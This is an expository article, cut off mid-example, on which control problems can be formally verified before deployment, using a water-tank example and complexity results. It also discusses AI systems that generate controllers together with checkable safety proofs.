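# Which control problems can be solved and verified in advance, and which are too open-ended

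## What it means to verify a controller before it runs

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into actions. A thermostat, for example, reads a temperature and switches a boiler on or off. Controllers, most of them now software, run waterworks, chemical reactors, power stations, railway signals and insulin pumps. Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, whether or not it is a factory. To verify a controller is to prove, from a mathematical description of the plant, that the plant will behave acceptably in every situation the description allows. Engineers can finish that proof for some plants before they switch the controller on, but for others they have to rely on testing, checks while the system runs, or human supervision.

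The difference matters more now that AI systems can write controllers. An operator who wants help with a pumping station can let an AI system run the pumps, or ask it for a program that runs them and a proof that the program is safe. The second option is available only where a proof is practical, which broadly means problems with few state variables, known dynamics, bounded disturbances, a stable environment and no opponent who can act in ways the model doesn't cover. A water tank with a single pump illustrates these five conditions and how a proof fails when one of them isn't met.

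### A tank and its proof

Water flows into the tank at a rate nobody controls and raises the level by 2 to 4 cm each time step. The pump removes 6 cm per step when it is on. The controller runs the pump whenever the level is 50 cm or higher. The tank must not run dry or overflow, so the level has to stay between 10 and 100 cm.

The state of a plant is the set of numbers needed to predict its next step, and the state dimension is how many of them there are. The tank has one, its level. The dynamics are the rules by which the state changes. A disturbance is an outside influence that the controller does not choose, in this case the inflow. If x is the level, w the inflow and u the pump's setting (1 for on, 0 for off), the dynamics are:

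next level = x + w − 6u, with w anywhere between 2 and 4.

The specification, a mathematical statement of which behaviour is acceptable, is that x stays between 10 and 100 at every step.

A plant can meet its specification now and still be certain to violate it later. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. A proof of safety therefore needs an invariant set, a set of states that the controlled plant never leaves once inside. If every state in the set is acceptable and the plant starts there, it stays safe indefinitely.

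For the tank, the levels from 46 cm up to (but not including) 54 cm form such a set. There are two cases to check:

- At a level of at least 46 and below 50, the pump is off. The level rises by 2 to 4 cm, so the next level is at least 48 and below 54.
- At a level of at least 50 and below 54, the pump is on. The level falls by 2 to 4 cm, so the next level is at least 46 and below 52.

Both cases end inside the set, so the same argument applies at every later step. Two lines of arithmetic therefore cover every possible history of inflows, which testing could not do. The level also stays within the safe range when it starts outside the set. From 10 cm it rises into the set within 18 steps, and from 100 cm it falls into the set within 24.

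An invariant set is one kind of certificate, a mathematical object whose checked properties imply safety or stability. Another is a barrier function, which is zero or more on a set of safe states and never turns negative along any path that starts in that set. For the tank, 4 − |x − 50| is a barrier function. A third kind, the Lyapunov function, works like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. It is positive everywhere except at the resting point and falls along every path the plant can take, which proves that the plant settles at that point.

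In this example, the switching rule came before the proof. In offline verified synthesis, a computer works out both before anyone uses the controller. A common method starts with all the acceptable states and deletes each one from which no action is sure to keep the plant within the remaining states, repeating until there are none left to delete. Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, state the condition that the surviving set K must meet: for every state in K, some control keeps the next state in K whatever the disturbance. On the tank, the method finishes at once because every level from 10 to 100 cm has at least one safe action. Leaving the pump off is safe at any level up to 96 cm, and running it is safe from 14 cm upwards.

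### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides this kind of argument into three parts and proposes them as a general scheme for AI safety. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how its actions affect them. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the tank, the world model is the equation with its range of inflows, the specification is the range from 10 to 100 cm, and the verifier has little more to check than the two cases above.

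Under the scheme, the world model must cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too much. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is a sound overapproximation. If the true inflow always stays between 2.5 and 3.5 cm, a model that allows 2 to 4 cm is sound, and a proof in that model holds for the real tank. The same approach can cover things that nobody can predict in detail. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for each of them. If a model allows too much, however, there may be no controller that can be proved to meet the specification.

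A proof holds only while the plant behaves as modeled. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a controller proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the tank's model fails on average at most once in a million one-minute steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a year is only about 59 percent. The actual risk may be far smaller, since a departure from the model need not cause an overflow, but the proof cannot show that. The funders and critics of this research disagree mainly about whether anyone can build good enough world models for more complicated systems.

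The specification can also be wrong. Engineers distinguish verification ("Did we build the system right?", as Hobbs and colleagues put it) from validation, which means checking whether it was the right system to build. If the tank's rim is actually at 45 cm, not 100 cm, the proof is still correct, but the water spills over before the pump switches on.

### An AI that writes the controller and an AI that acts

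If a language model operated the pump directly, reading the level and answering "on" or "off" at every step, a proof would have to cover every answer it might give. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of such arrangements, lists the obstacles: the models are slow compared with the fast inner loops of many plants, the same prompt can produce different outputs, and some outputs are plausible but wrong. Du and Chan favour an intermediate arrangement, in which the language model adjusts goals and limits every few seconds or minutes while a certified controller runs the fast inner loops.

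When an AI writes the controller, it finishes before the plant starts. The plant then runs a fixed program, which for the tank is a single comparison with the number 50. The proof concerns only that program, so it doesn't matter how the AI arrived at it or whether the AI is trustworthy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a loop in which a model generates a program, an independent tool checks it, and any counterexample goes back to the model for another attempt. Trust then depends on the specification and the checking tool.

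This works because checking a certificate usually takes much less work than finding one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann relies on this difference by having AI do the search while the checker stays small. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, sketches the sequence for an electricity grid. A general AI system produces a narrow application with a proof, a separate program checks the proof before deployment, and operators then monitor whether the grid still matches the model.

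Existing systems of this type differ in how much they prove. In *AI Control Scientist* (2026), language-model agents write controller code from a specification, and a tool checks the syntax and the control theory and returns any errors for the agents to correct. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026) uses a similar loop and also produces a controller that runs without the language model, but it checks the controller with test suites, which cover only the cases someone included.

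Even a perfect checker can only prove that a controller meets its written specification, which may not match what people want. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) starts from requirements in ordinary language, which a language model may misread, so a proof can be correct but establish the wrong property. To limit this risk, the system either issues a controller or abstains, and a statistical calibration step keeps the probability of issuing one that violates the intended requirement below a chosen limit.

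### Before running or while running

Offline synthesis works out in advance what the controller will do in every modelled situation, while online checking examines each proposed action, or the next few steps, as the system runs. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and his F-16 went into a dive. A collision-avoidance system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. The system only had to detect when a recovery could wait no longer, so it did not depend on any proof about the pilot.

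The tank could also use an unverified program that times its pumping to use cheap electricity, with a small checker that refuses "off" above 96 cm and "on" below 14 cm. The checker stays the same however complicated the program becomes, which is much of the appeal of online checking. Online checking usually needs a fallback controller, a simple verified one that takes over when the main controller may leave the safe region.

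Offline methods have to analyse everything ahead of time, which *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) calls infeasible for complex environments. Online methods can ignore situations that are not about to arise, but *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) points out that they cannot predict safety for infinitely many states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that an online check that overruns its time slot also undermines the guarantee. Safe sets computed at the design stage are quick to consult, they add, but overcautious because they have to allow for conditions that may not currently hold. Their method computes many such sets offline and picks among them as conditions change. On a mobile robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on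 average and 4.13 at worst.

Other recent methods differ in how much they verify before deployment and how much they leave to runtime. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) certifies as much of the state space as possible before deployment and checks the rest at runtime. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses failed proofs to find where a controller needs correcting, corrects it and verifies it again, so that no runtime check is necessary. Sonmez and colleagues instead recompute the safe set during operation. This took less than a tenth of a second in their simulated left turn across traffic, but the driving program was only penalized for leaving the set, so they claim no formal guarantee for the car.

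All of these methods depend on a model. Online checking needs less of the model at any one moment, but if the model has the wrong pump capacity, the checker will approve the wrong actions.

### Five ways to break the proof

**Low state dimension.** If ten such tanks are connected so that each pump empties into the next tank, the state is ten numbers. Dividing each tank's range into 100 levels gives 100 to the power 10, or 10^20, cells. Checking each cell once, at a billion cells per second, would take more than 3,000 years. Ten separate tanks would be easy, because each would have its own short proof. The standard method for computing the largest invariant set dates from 1972, and according to *Controlled invariant sets* (2021) it scales poorly with dimension and may never finish.

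Special structure can greatly reduce the computation. Sonmez and colleagues handled 10^14 cells in under two minutes on one graphics card, but their grids had three dimensions and their systems were monotone, meaning that a better starting state never leads to a worse next one. Their method stores one number per column of cells, which for ten tanks would still mean 10^18 numbers. It also requires that any state better than a safe one is also safe, which rules out a tank with both a minimum and a maximum level. Someone may find a shortcut for the ten tanks, like the two-case argument for one tank, but none is guaranteed to exist. Complexity theory addresses how much of the computation is unavoidable.

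**Known dynamics.** The dynamics need to be known only within limits. For example, the proof doesn't require the pump's exact capacity. For any capacity between 4 and 42 cm, the levels from 10 to 54 cm form an invariant set under the same switching rule. A capacity of at least 4 cm cancels the largest inflow, and one of at most 42 cm cannot take the level from 50 to below 10 cm in one step. If the capacity could be anything, the proof would fail, because a pump that removes 3 cm cannot keep up with an inflow of 4 cm.

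**Bounded disturbances.** If the inflow reaches 7 cm, the level can rise by 1 cm per step even with the pump on, and 51 such steps take it from 50 cm past 100 cm. A different switching rule would not help, since even a pump that never stops removes less water than flows in. The deletion method also finds no safe set, because it removes levels from the top of the range, round after round, until none remain. An inflow of up to 6 cm would have been harmless. The estimate of 4 cm may come from years of records, and the proof would no longer apply in a storm larger than any on record, even though it contains no error.

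**A stationary environment** is one whose dynamics and disturbance limits do not change while the controller is in use. Pumps wear out. If wear cuts the capacity from 6 to 3 cm, an inflow of 4 cm again raises the level by 1 cm per step, and the tank can overflow as it did in the flood, even though every number in the proof was correct when someone checked it. An engineer who expects wear can include it in the model, and the proof still holds as long as the capacity stays at 4 cm or more. Monitoring also helps. In the original model a running pump always lowers the level by at least 2 cm, so if the level rises in even one step with the pump on, the model no longer fits. Ammann's plan includes run-time monitoring for this purpose.

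**No adaptive adversary outside the model.** An adaptive adversary is an opponent who observes the controller and chooses actions to defeat it. Suppose one tampers with the level sensor so that it always reads 40 cm. The pump stays off, and a tank that stood at 50 cm overflows after 13 to 26 steps. The controller behaves as verified, but the model assumed that the sensor reading was correct.

A worst-case proof already covers some opponents, so the last condition is easy to overstate. A saboteur at the inlet valve could know the program, watch the level and pick the most harmful inflow at every step, and the proof would still hold as long as the inflow stayed between 2 and 4 cm, because the two cases cover every inflow in that range. Treating the disturbance as an adversary is standard. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013), for example,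 computes its safe sets against an adversarial disturbance.

Here, a probabilistic guarantee can be weaker than a worst-case one. If the pump removes 3.5 cm per step and random inflows average 3 cm, the level tends to fall whenever the pump runs, and an overflow is extremely unlikely. But an opponent who holds the inflow at 4 cm raises the level by half a centimetre per step and eventually floods the room.

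An opponent matters, then, when they can do something the model leaves out. Even the false reading would be manageable if the model included it and limited its size. If the sensor is off by at most 5 cm, for whatever reason, the levels from 41 to 59 cm form an invariant set, and a forger confined to that error is as harmless as the saboteur at the valve. If a forger can make the sensor display any number, no controller that relies on that sensor alone can be safe.

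### What makes a problem open-ended

A control problem is open-ended when nobody can list in advance the states, events or opponents' moves that matter to it, or bound them tightly enough to be useful. For example, the assumption that a sensor may show anything covers a forged reading, but no controller can satisfy a specification under that assumption.

A problem can be very large without being open-ended. The ten connected tanks have an enormous number of states, but their model describes all of them, so a better algorithm might solve the problem. More computing power would not help with the tank with the forged sensor, because a fact about the world is missing. Zheng and colleagues place autonomous vehicles and drones in this second group, since designers cannot fully anticipate the conditions these systems will meet.

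Sometimes nobody can write a precise specification. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it and what that person does next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The tank's specification is a range in centimetres. But running a waterworks that contains the tank also involves deciding how to respond to a break-in or an unfamiliar contaminant, and a proof about the pump does not cover those decisions.

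## What theorems say about each condition

The proof for the single water tank took two lines of arithmetic. For plants with more variables, rougher dynamics or poorer sensors, mathematicians have worked out how fast the effort grows, and for some classes of problem they have proved that no general method exists. An algorithm whose running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time) usually stays usable as problems get bigger, but one whose running time multiplies with each added variable (exponential time) soon becomes too slow. A class of problems is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every problem in it, however long the algorithm runs.

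### Dimension

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the largest safe set of a plant with almost any kind of dynamics. It treats safety as a game. In the version that Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, set out, one player picks the control and tries to keep the plant away from the unsafe states, while the other picks the disturbance and tries to push it in. Let l(x) be the safety margin at state x, which is negative if the state is unacceptable. For the tank, it is the distance in centimetres to the nearer of the two limits. The value function V gives the smallest margin that will ever occur, starting from x, when both players do their best:

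V(x) = min over disturbance strategies d, max over controls u, min over times t, of l(x(t)).

If V(x) is zero or more, the controller can keep the plant safe from x whatever the disturbance does. At 20 cm, the tank's value is 10, because the margin is 10 cm now and grows if the pump stays off. For a plant that moves in steps, V also satisfies a rule that a computer can apply over and over until nothing changes. For the tank, it is:

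V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over w, of V(x + w − 6u) }.

The disturbance has an advantage in this game because it may depend on the control chosen at the same instant. Bansal and colleagues explain that real wind or water does not react to a controller this way. But a guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, including the one that happens to be worst for whatever the controller does.

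Several of the five conditions are assumptions of this theory. The control and the disturbance must each stay within a bounded set, and the dynamics must be a known function that does not change too abruptly from one state to the next. If the tank's inflow had no upper limit, V would be negative at every level.

The equations hold for any number of variables, so low dimension is not an assumption. But solving them usually means storing V at every point of a grid, which becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With n state variables, 100 points per axis and 8 bytes per point, the grid takes up 8 × 100ⁿ bytes. Three dimensions need 8 megabytes, six need 8 terabytes and ten need 800 exabytes. Even with only 20 points per axis, ten dimensions need about 80 terabytes. A finer grid takes more time as well as more memory, because the usual numerical schemes are stable only if the time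 step shrinks with the grid spacing. Halving the spacing in six dimensions multiplies the number of points by 64 and doubles the number of time steps.

*Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) put the practical limit at about five dimensions, though its method could handle more if the plant split exactly into smaller overlapping parts. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) put the limit at six on standard hardware. That is roughly what the formula predicts, since each added dimension multiplies the memory needed by a hundred. The 2026 paper's example, a car on a race track, has five state variables. Its grid used 122 and 82 points for the two position variables but only 13 for speed and 17 for turn rate, which kept the total to about 159 million points.

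An engineer may be able to avoid the grid by writing down a barrier function directly, since the function only has to satisfy an inequality. Wang and colleagues note that there is no general method for finding one, and that the resulting safe set is often smaller than the largest possible. When they applied one standard construction to the race car, the set was too large instead. The construction assumes unlimited acceleration, which the car did not have, and the "safe" set included many states from which the car could not stay on the track.

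Neural networks can approximate V in far more dimensions. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, list published results with up to 112 dimensions. But an approximation is not a proof by itself, and they list checking that it preserves the guarantee as an unsolved challenge.

### Linear and monotone plants

Dimension is much less of an obstacle if the dynamics are linear. Suppose the state x is a list of n numbers that changes by the rule next x = Ax + w, where A is a fixed table of coefficients. After k steps:

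x(k) = Aᵏx(0) + Aᵏ⁻¹w(0) + … + w(k−1).

The starting state and each disturbance contribute separate terms to a variable's value, so a computer can find the highest value the variable can reach by maximizing each term separately and adding the results. If the limits on the starting state and the disturbances are also linear, each maximization is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

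Additional structure can make very large problems tractable. In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) handled systems of up to that size in which most variables affect few others, the starting states vary in only a few directions, and the safety requirement concerns a few combinations of variables. Their method checks safety at specific time steps for a system whose behaviour is already fixed, and does not search for a controller. For control problems with linear dynamics, Bansal and colleagues describe a formula that gives V at any chosen state by solving an optimization problem, again without a grid.

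A different shortcut works for monotone plants, in which a higher start or a higher disturbance never leads to a lower state later. Ten tanks that drain into one another through open pipes are monotone, since extra water in one tank never leaves less in another. Simulating the tanks twice, once with the lowest starting levels and inflows and once with the highest, is enough to bound every possible history. Each simulation tracks ten numbers, whereas a grid would have 10²⁰ cells.

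The tank with the pump loses this property because of its controller. From 49 cm, the pump stays off and the level rises to at least 51 cm. From 50 cm, the pump runs and the level falls to 48 cm or below, so a higher starting level leads to a lower next level.

A generalization called mixed monotonicity covers such cases. It separates the influences that push a variable up from those that push it down, and simulates a lower and an upper bound together. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a single simulation with 2n variables gives a box that contains every reachable state of an n-variable plant. *Computing Robustly Forward Invariant Sets for Mixed-Monotone Systems* (2020) uses the same doubled system to find invariant sets. According to *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020), every system of the general form it considers is mixed monotone, but the tightness of the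 box varies. Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations*, point out that monotone systems allow the smallest box that contains the reachable states, while the mixed version generally gives a larger one. If the box is so large that it overlaps the unsafe states, the calculation doesn't show whether the plant can reach them.

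Other methods track the set of reachable states as a geometric shape, and for some shapes the computation required grows only polynomially with dimension. Wang and colleagues note that these methods verify a given controller from a given starting set, so they don't find the largest safe set, and that their errors can build up from step to step.

### Plants that switch between modes

Many plants combine continuous quantities with a few discrete modes, such as pump on and pump off. A hybrid automaton is a mathematical model of such a plant. The basic safety question, called reachability, is whether the automaton can ever get from its starting states to a bad one.

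In 1995, Henzinger and others found a boundary between automata for which an algorithm can answer this question and those for which none can. The journal version, *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998), introduces the main class with a water tank whose level falls at 2 to 4 cm per second or rises at 1 to 3, depending on a valve. Automata in this class are rectangular, meaning that in each mode every variable changes at a rate within a fixed interval. A rectangular automaton is initialized if each variable takes a new value from a fixed interval whenever a mode change alters its range of rates.

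Reachability is decidable for initialized rectangular automata. The proof converts an automaton with n variables into one with 2n + 1 clocks, for which an algorithm was already known. The algorithm needs memory polynomial in the size of the description, though its running time may be exponential. Without the requirement of fresh values, reachability is undecidable, even for automata whose variables are all clocks except for one stopwatch, a variable that either runs at rate 1 or stands still.

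Mitra's lecture slides, *Reachability analysis*, give the argument using two-counter machines, which are very simple computers that can still run any program. A continuous variable can store a counter of any size, for instance by holding 1/2ⁿ when the counter is at n. One can then build an automaton that reaches a bad state exactly when a given program halts. Since no algorithm can tell in general whether a program halts, none can decide safety for this class of automata.

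Some reachability problems become decidable when they cover only a limited period. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that this happens for rectangular automata whose variables never decrease, but that the problem stays undecidable when rates can be both positive and negative. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) proves that the decidable case is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance.

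Engineers can also replace a difficult plant with a sound overapproximation that is easier to analyse. Henzinger and Majumdar note in *Symbolic Model Checking for Rectangular Hybrid Systems* that rectangular automata can approximate nonlinear dynamics as closely as one likes. A closer approximation generally needs more modes, which makes the automaton larger and harder to analyse.

### Specifications

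The tank's specification is the simplest kind, a condition that must always hold. Other specifications describe sequences of events, such as "whenever an operator requests a flush, the tank eventually empties". Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such requirements by adding terms like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In LTL synthesis, the computer receives a formula and either produces a controller that satisfies it for every sequence of inputs or reports that no such controller exists.

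Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, showed that synthesizing a reactive module from a formula of length n takes doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Ignoring constants, that is about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, attribute this running time to translating the formula into an automaton and then making that automaton deterministic, each of which can increase the size exponentially. They write that the result gave synthesis a reputation as "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged many practitioners from trying it.

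Bloem and colleagues avoid both translations by restricting the form of the specification. Their fragment, called GR(1), consists of formulas of this kind:

if p₁, …, pₘ each hold again and again forever, then q₁, …, qₙ each hold again and again forever.

The p's are assumptions about the environment and the q's are guarantees by the controller. For a waterworks, a specification might require that if the power supply keeps coming back, the controller keeps flushing each of ten tanks. Users can add rules about permitted moves, which cover ordinary safety requirements. With m assumptions and n guarantees, synthesis takes at most on the order of m × n × N² steps, where N is the number of states and each step is an operation on a whole set of states.

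That is polynomial in N, but N grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty on-off variables give about a million states, so N² is about 10¹². GR(1) removes the extra computation due to the specification, but not the exponential growth due to adding variables. It also cannot express everything in LTL. For example, it cannot express a guarantee that covers several request-response pairs at once, where each response must keep recurring if its own request does.

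### Opponents and the order of moves

In all these games, the quantifier "for every" represents the opponent. The condition for a safe set, for example, requires a control that works for every disturbance. According to Bloem and colleagues, two attempts at synthesis before 1989 left this out and tested only whether the specification could be satisfied at all, which assumes that the environment cooperates. A tank whose pump removes 3 cm per step would pass that test because the pump can handle some inflows, such as a steady 2 cm.

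The order of the quantifiers matters too. In the GR(1) game, the environment moves first and the controller sees the move before responding, but in the Hamilton-Jacobi game the disturbance is chosen last. Suppose the tank's level had to stay within a band only 7 cm wide. A controller that learned each inflow before setting the pump could keep it there by switching the pump on only when the level would otherwise leave the band. A controller that had to set the pump first would fail. In the middle of the band, an inflow of 4 cm takes the level over the top if the pump is off, and an inflow of 2 cm takes it below the bottom if the pump is on. The controller can't reliably avoid the middle either, because the next level is uncertain by 2 cm and no safe part of the band is that wide.

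An opponent adds variables to the state if it has a position and speed of its own, but not if it acts only through the disturbance. Bansal and colleagues treat two aircraft on a collision course as a game in which one pilot's steering is the control and the other's is the disturbance. But they say three-vehicle problems were intractable for the method until researchers found a way to combine the two-vehicle solutions.

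### What the controller can observe

So far the controller has known the full state. Results about Markov decision processes show that control can be much harder without that knowledge. In these models, the next state is random, with known probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Researchers had long known that if the controller sees the state, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that if the controller gets only partial information, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. They also found that, most likely, no efficient controller can carry out an optimal policy as the system runs, "even if an arbitrary amount of precomputation is allowed".

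Both of their results on partial information concern a limited number of steps. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved that if the process may run forever, no algorithm can decide in general whether a good enough policy exists. The proof requires both an unlimited horizon and a controller that has only probabilistic information about the state.

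Much of the difficulty comes from accumulating uncertainty. A controller that never sees the state has to track a probability for each possible state, and there are infinitely many combinations of these probabilities. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) studied processes in which the exact state is revealed again and again with probability 1, as when a machine occasionally resets and signals that it has done so. For two classes of such processes, they built exact algorithms that track only which states are possible, not how probable each one is. The number of sets of possible states is finite but can be large, reaching about a million with only 20 states. Learning the state can also take a long time. In one of their examples, a process with 12 states runs for at least 1,023 steps before there is any chance of learning its state.

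Another restriction, limiting the controller's memory, makes it easier to solve one such problem, reaching a goal with a probability as close to 1 as desired. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that, with this limit, finding a policy may take exponential time, but a proof that one exists can be checked quickly.

A worst-case safety requirement is easier than these probabilistic ones. If a plant has N states, the controller can track the set of states the plant might be in. There are fewer than 2ᴺ such sets, so an algorithm can search them all, although the search is exponentially larger than for a fully observed plant. A sensor error with a known limit adds little difficulty. If the tank's sensor is off by at most 5 cm, the possible levels span at most 10 cm, and the proof stays short.

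Designing several controllers that receive different observations is much harder than designing one. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues found that the problem is already hard for nondeterministic exponential time with two controllers, even over a limited number of steps. Distributed synthesis from LTL specifications is undecidable in general, which Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 for two controllers that receive different inputs and cannot communicate.

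Communication over an unreliable link does not always make synthesis decidable. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) considers two controllers that exchange messages in rounds. Synthesis is undecidable even though at least one of the two messages arrives in every round and each contains everything its sender knows. A sender doesn't learn at once whether its latest message arrived, and with three possible outcomes per round, there are 3ʳ possible histories after r rounds. This uncertainty can store the counters of a two-counter machine, much as the continuous variables of a hybrid automaton can. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of restrictions on the link, synthesis is decidable exactly when the two controllers can repeatedly reach agreement within a bounded time.

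Two pumping stations at opposite ends of a main could have this difficulty, while a single control room that receives every reading would not. Full observation, or at least a known limit on measurement error, should therefore be added to the five conditions.

### Disturbances without a known limit

Sometimes engineers know how likely different disturbances are but cannot set a limit on their size. Suppose the tank's inflow in each one-minute step is independent and follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. Then no level is completely safe, and if the tank runs forever it will eventually overflow. Engineers can still prove an upper bound on the probability of an overflow within a stated time.

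The certificate is a function W that is never negative, is at least 1 at every level where the tank overflows, and rises by at most c per step on average. The probability of an overflow within T steps is then at most W(start) + cT, because a quantity whose average is tiny can't often reach 1. For the tank, W(x) = e^(6(x − 100)) works. When the pump is on, the average of W stays the same at each step. When it is off, the level is below 50 cm and the average next value of W is less than e⁻²⁶⁴, so c = e⁻²⁶⁴. For a tank that starts at 50 cm, the probability of an overflow within a year is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

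No real tank is that safe, and the figure depends heavily on the assumed distribution. The inflow could instead be 2.98 cm in nearly every step and jump to 60 cm once in 3,250 steps on average. It would have the same mean and standard deviation as before, but it would flood the tank about every 54 hours. Engineers can learn little about such rare jumps from years of ordinary readings, and in a storm the inflows of successive minutes are not independent.

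Probabilistic methods are still useful where the distribution of disturbances is well understood. Ganai and colleagues observe that planning for the worst disturbance can make a controller excessively cautious. Researchers are adapting many of the worst-case tools to random disturbances. *Forward Reachability for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Mixed-Monotonicity and Stochastic Order* (2024) adapts the boxes used for mixed-monotone systems.

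### Dynamics that change

A proof can guarantee safety for a fixed period if there is a limit on how fast the plant changes. The tank's pump starts with a capacity of 6 cm per step and needs at least 4. If wear reduces the capacity by at most 0.1 cm a month, the proof holds for 20 months. An inspection can renew it. If a technician measures the capacity at 5.5 cm, give or take 0.2, it is at least 5.3 cm and the tank is safe for another 13 months. Without a limit on the rate of wear, the inspection would show only that the tank is safe that day.

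A more precise analysis would treat the capacity as a second state variable that falls by an uncertain amount each month. The same methods would apply, but the grid would be a hundred times larger. When the rate of change is known, adding a state variable in this way makes a nonstationary problem stationary but increases its dimension.

Knowing that the environment will eventually settle down is less useful. Bollig and colleagues show that, in their setting, this guarantee does not affect whether a safety specification is achievable. A safety violation happens after a finite time, and the guarantee does not restrict what can happen before then.

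If no limit on the disturbances is known in advance, a controller can try to estimate one as it runs. Bansal and colleagues describe a small quadrotor that learned to fly while a safety controller, based on a simple model, could take over. The system updated its estimate of the disturbances from flight data and intervened when the computed guarantee required it or when new observations reduced confidence in the guarantee. In one experiment, the quadrotor backed away from a strong disturbance the researchers had introduced. Such a guarantee is partly statistical because it depends on how well past data predict the next few seconds.

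### What worst-case results leave open

Even when a theorem shows that a class of problems is undecidable, a particular member can be easy to verify. In continuous time, the tank's level rises at one range of rates when the pump is off and falls at another when it is on, and the level is not reset when the pump switches. The tank is therefore an uninitialized rectangular automaton. Reachability is undecidable for that class, but two lines of arithmetic are enough to prove that the tank is safe.

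Undecidability rules out a single algorithm that always gives the right answer, but a tool can still answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know" and be right whenever it answers "safe" or "unsafe". The instances that make these classes undecidable also differ from most equipment. For example, if a variable stores a counter n as 1/2ⁿ, the system has to distinguish 1/2⁴⁰ from 1/2⁴¹, which no level sensor can do. This gives reason to hope that engineered systems are easier than the worst case, but doesn't prove it.

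Doubly exponential bounds can mislead in the same way. Michaud and Colange's *Reactive Synthesis from LTL Specification with Spot* describes a tool built on an approach that was widely thought impractical because of such bounds. The tool came second in its track of a 2017 synthesis competition. Specifications that people write tend to be more regular than those in the lower-bound proofs, and many have small controllers. *Reactive Synthesis* describes bounded synthesis, which avoids translating the specification to a deterministic automaton, the step that causes the doubly exponential growth.

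A proof that a problem is decidable or solvable in polynomial time also does not guarantee a usable tool. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is useless for a ten-tank system with 10²⁰ states, and Henzinger and Majumdar remark that the original decidability proofs for rectangular automata did not suggest practical algorithms.

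## What synthesis and verification tools have managed in tests

Experiments give some idea of how often a tool will succeed on real equations, which worst-case theorems do not, but the guarantees in these experiments differ in strength. An exact proof covers every state and disturbance in the model, while a statistical guarantee allows exceptions. For example, if 688 randomly chosen starting levels for the tank are all safe, an engineer can be 99.9 percent confident that at least 99 percent of levels are safe. An empirical result, such as a month without an overflow, covers only the situations that came up.

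The figure would still be 688 for a plant with a thousand state variables, which helps explain why the largest systems in published tests tend to have the weaker guarantees.

### An exact proof, step by step

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes a certificate and, where necessary, a controller. A program then lists the proof obligations, the inequalities that must hold for the certificate to be valid, and tests them on a few thousand sample states to weed out bad proposals. For most of the remaining obligations, automated solvers search for a counterexample or a proof that none exists. If the solvers run out of time or give no clear answer, the language model writes a proof for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the model, which can propose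 another certificate but cannot weaken the obligations.

Their running example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and two controls, u₁ and u₂, which must stay between −1 and 1:

rate of change of x₁ = x₂ + u₁

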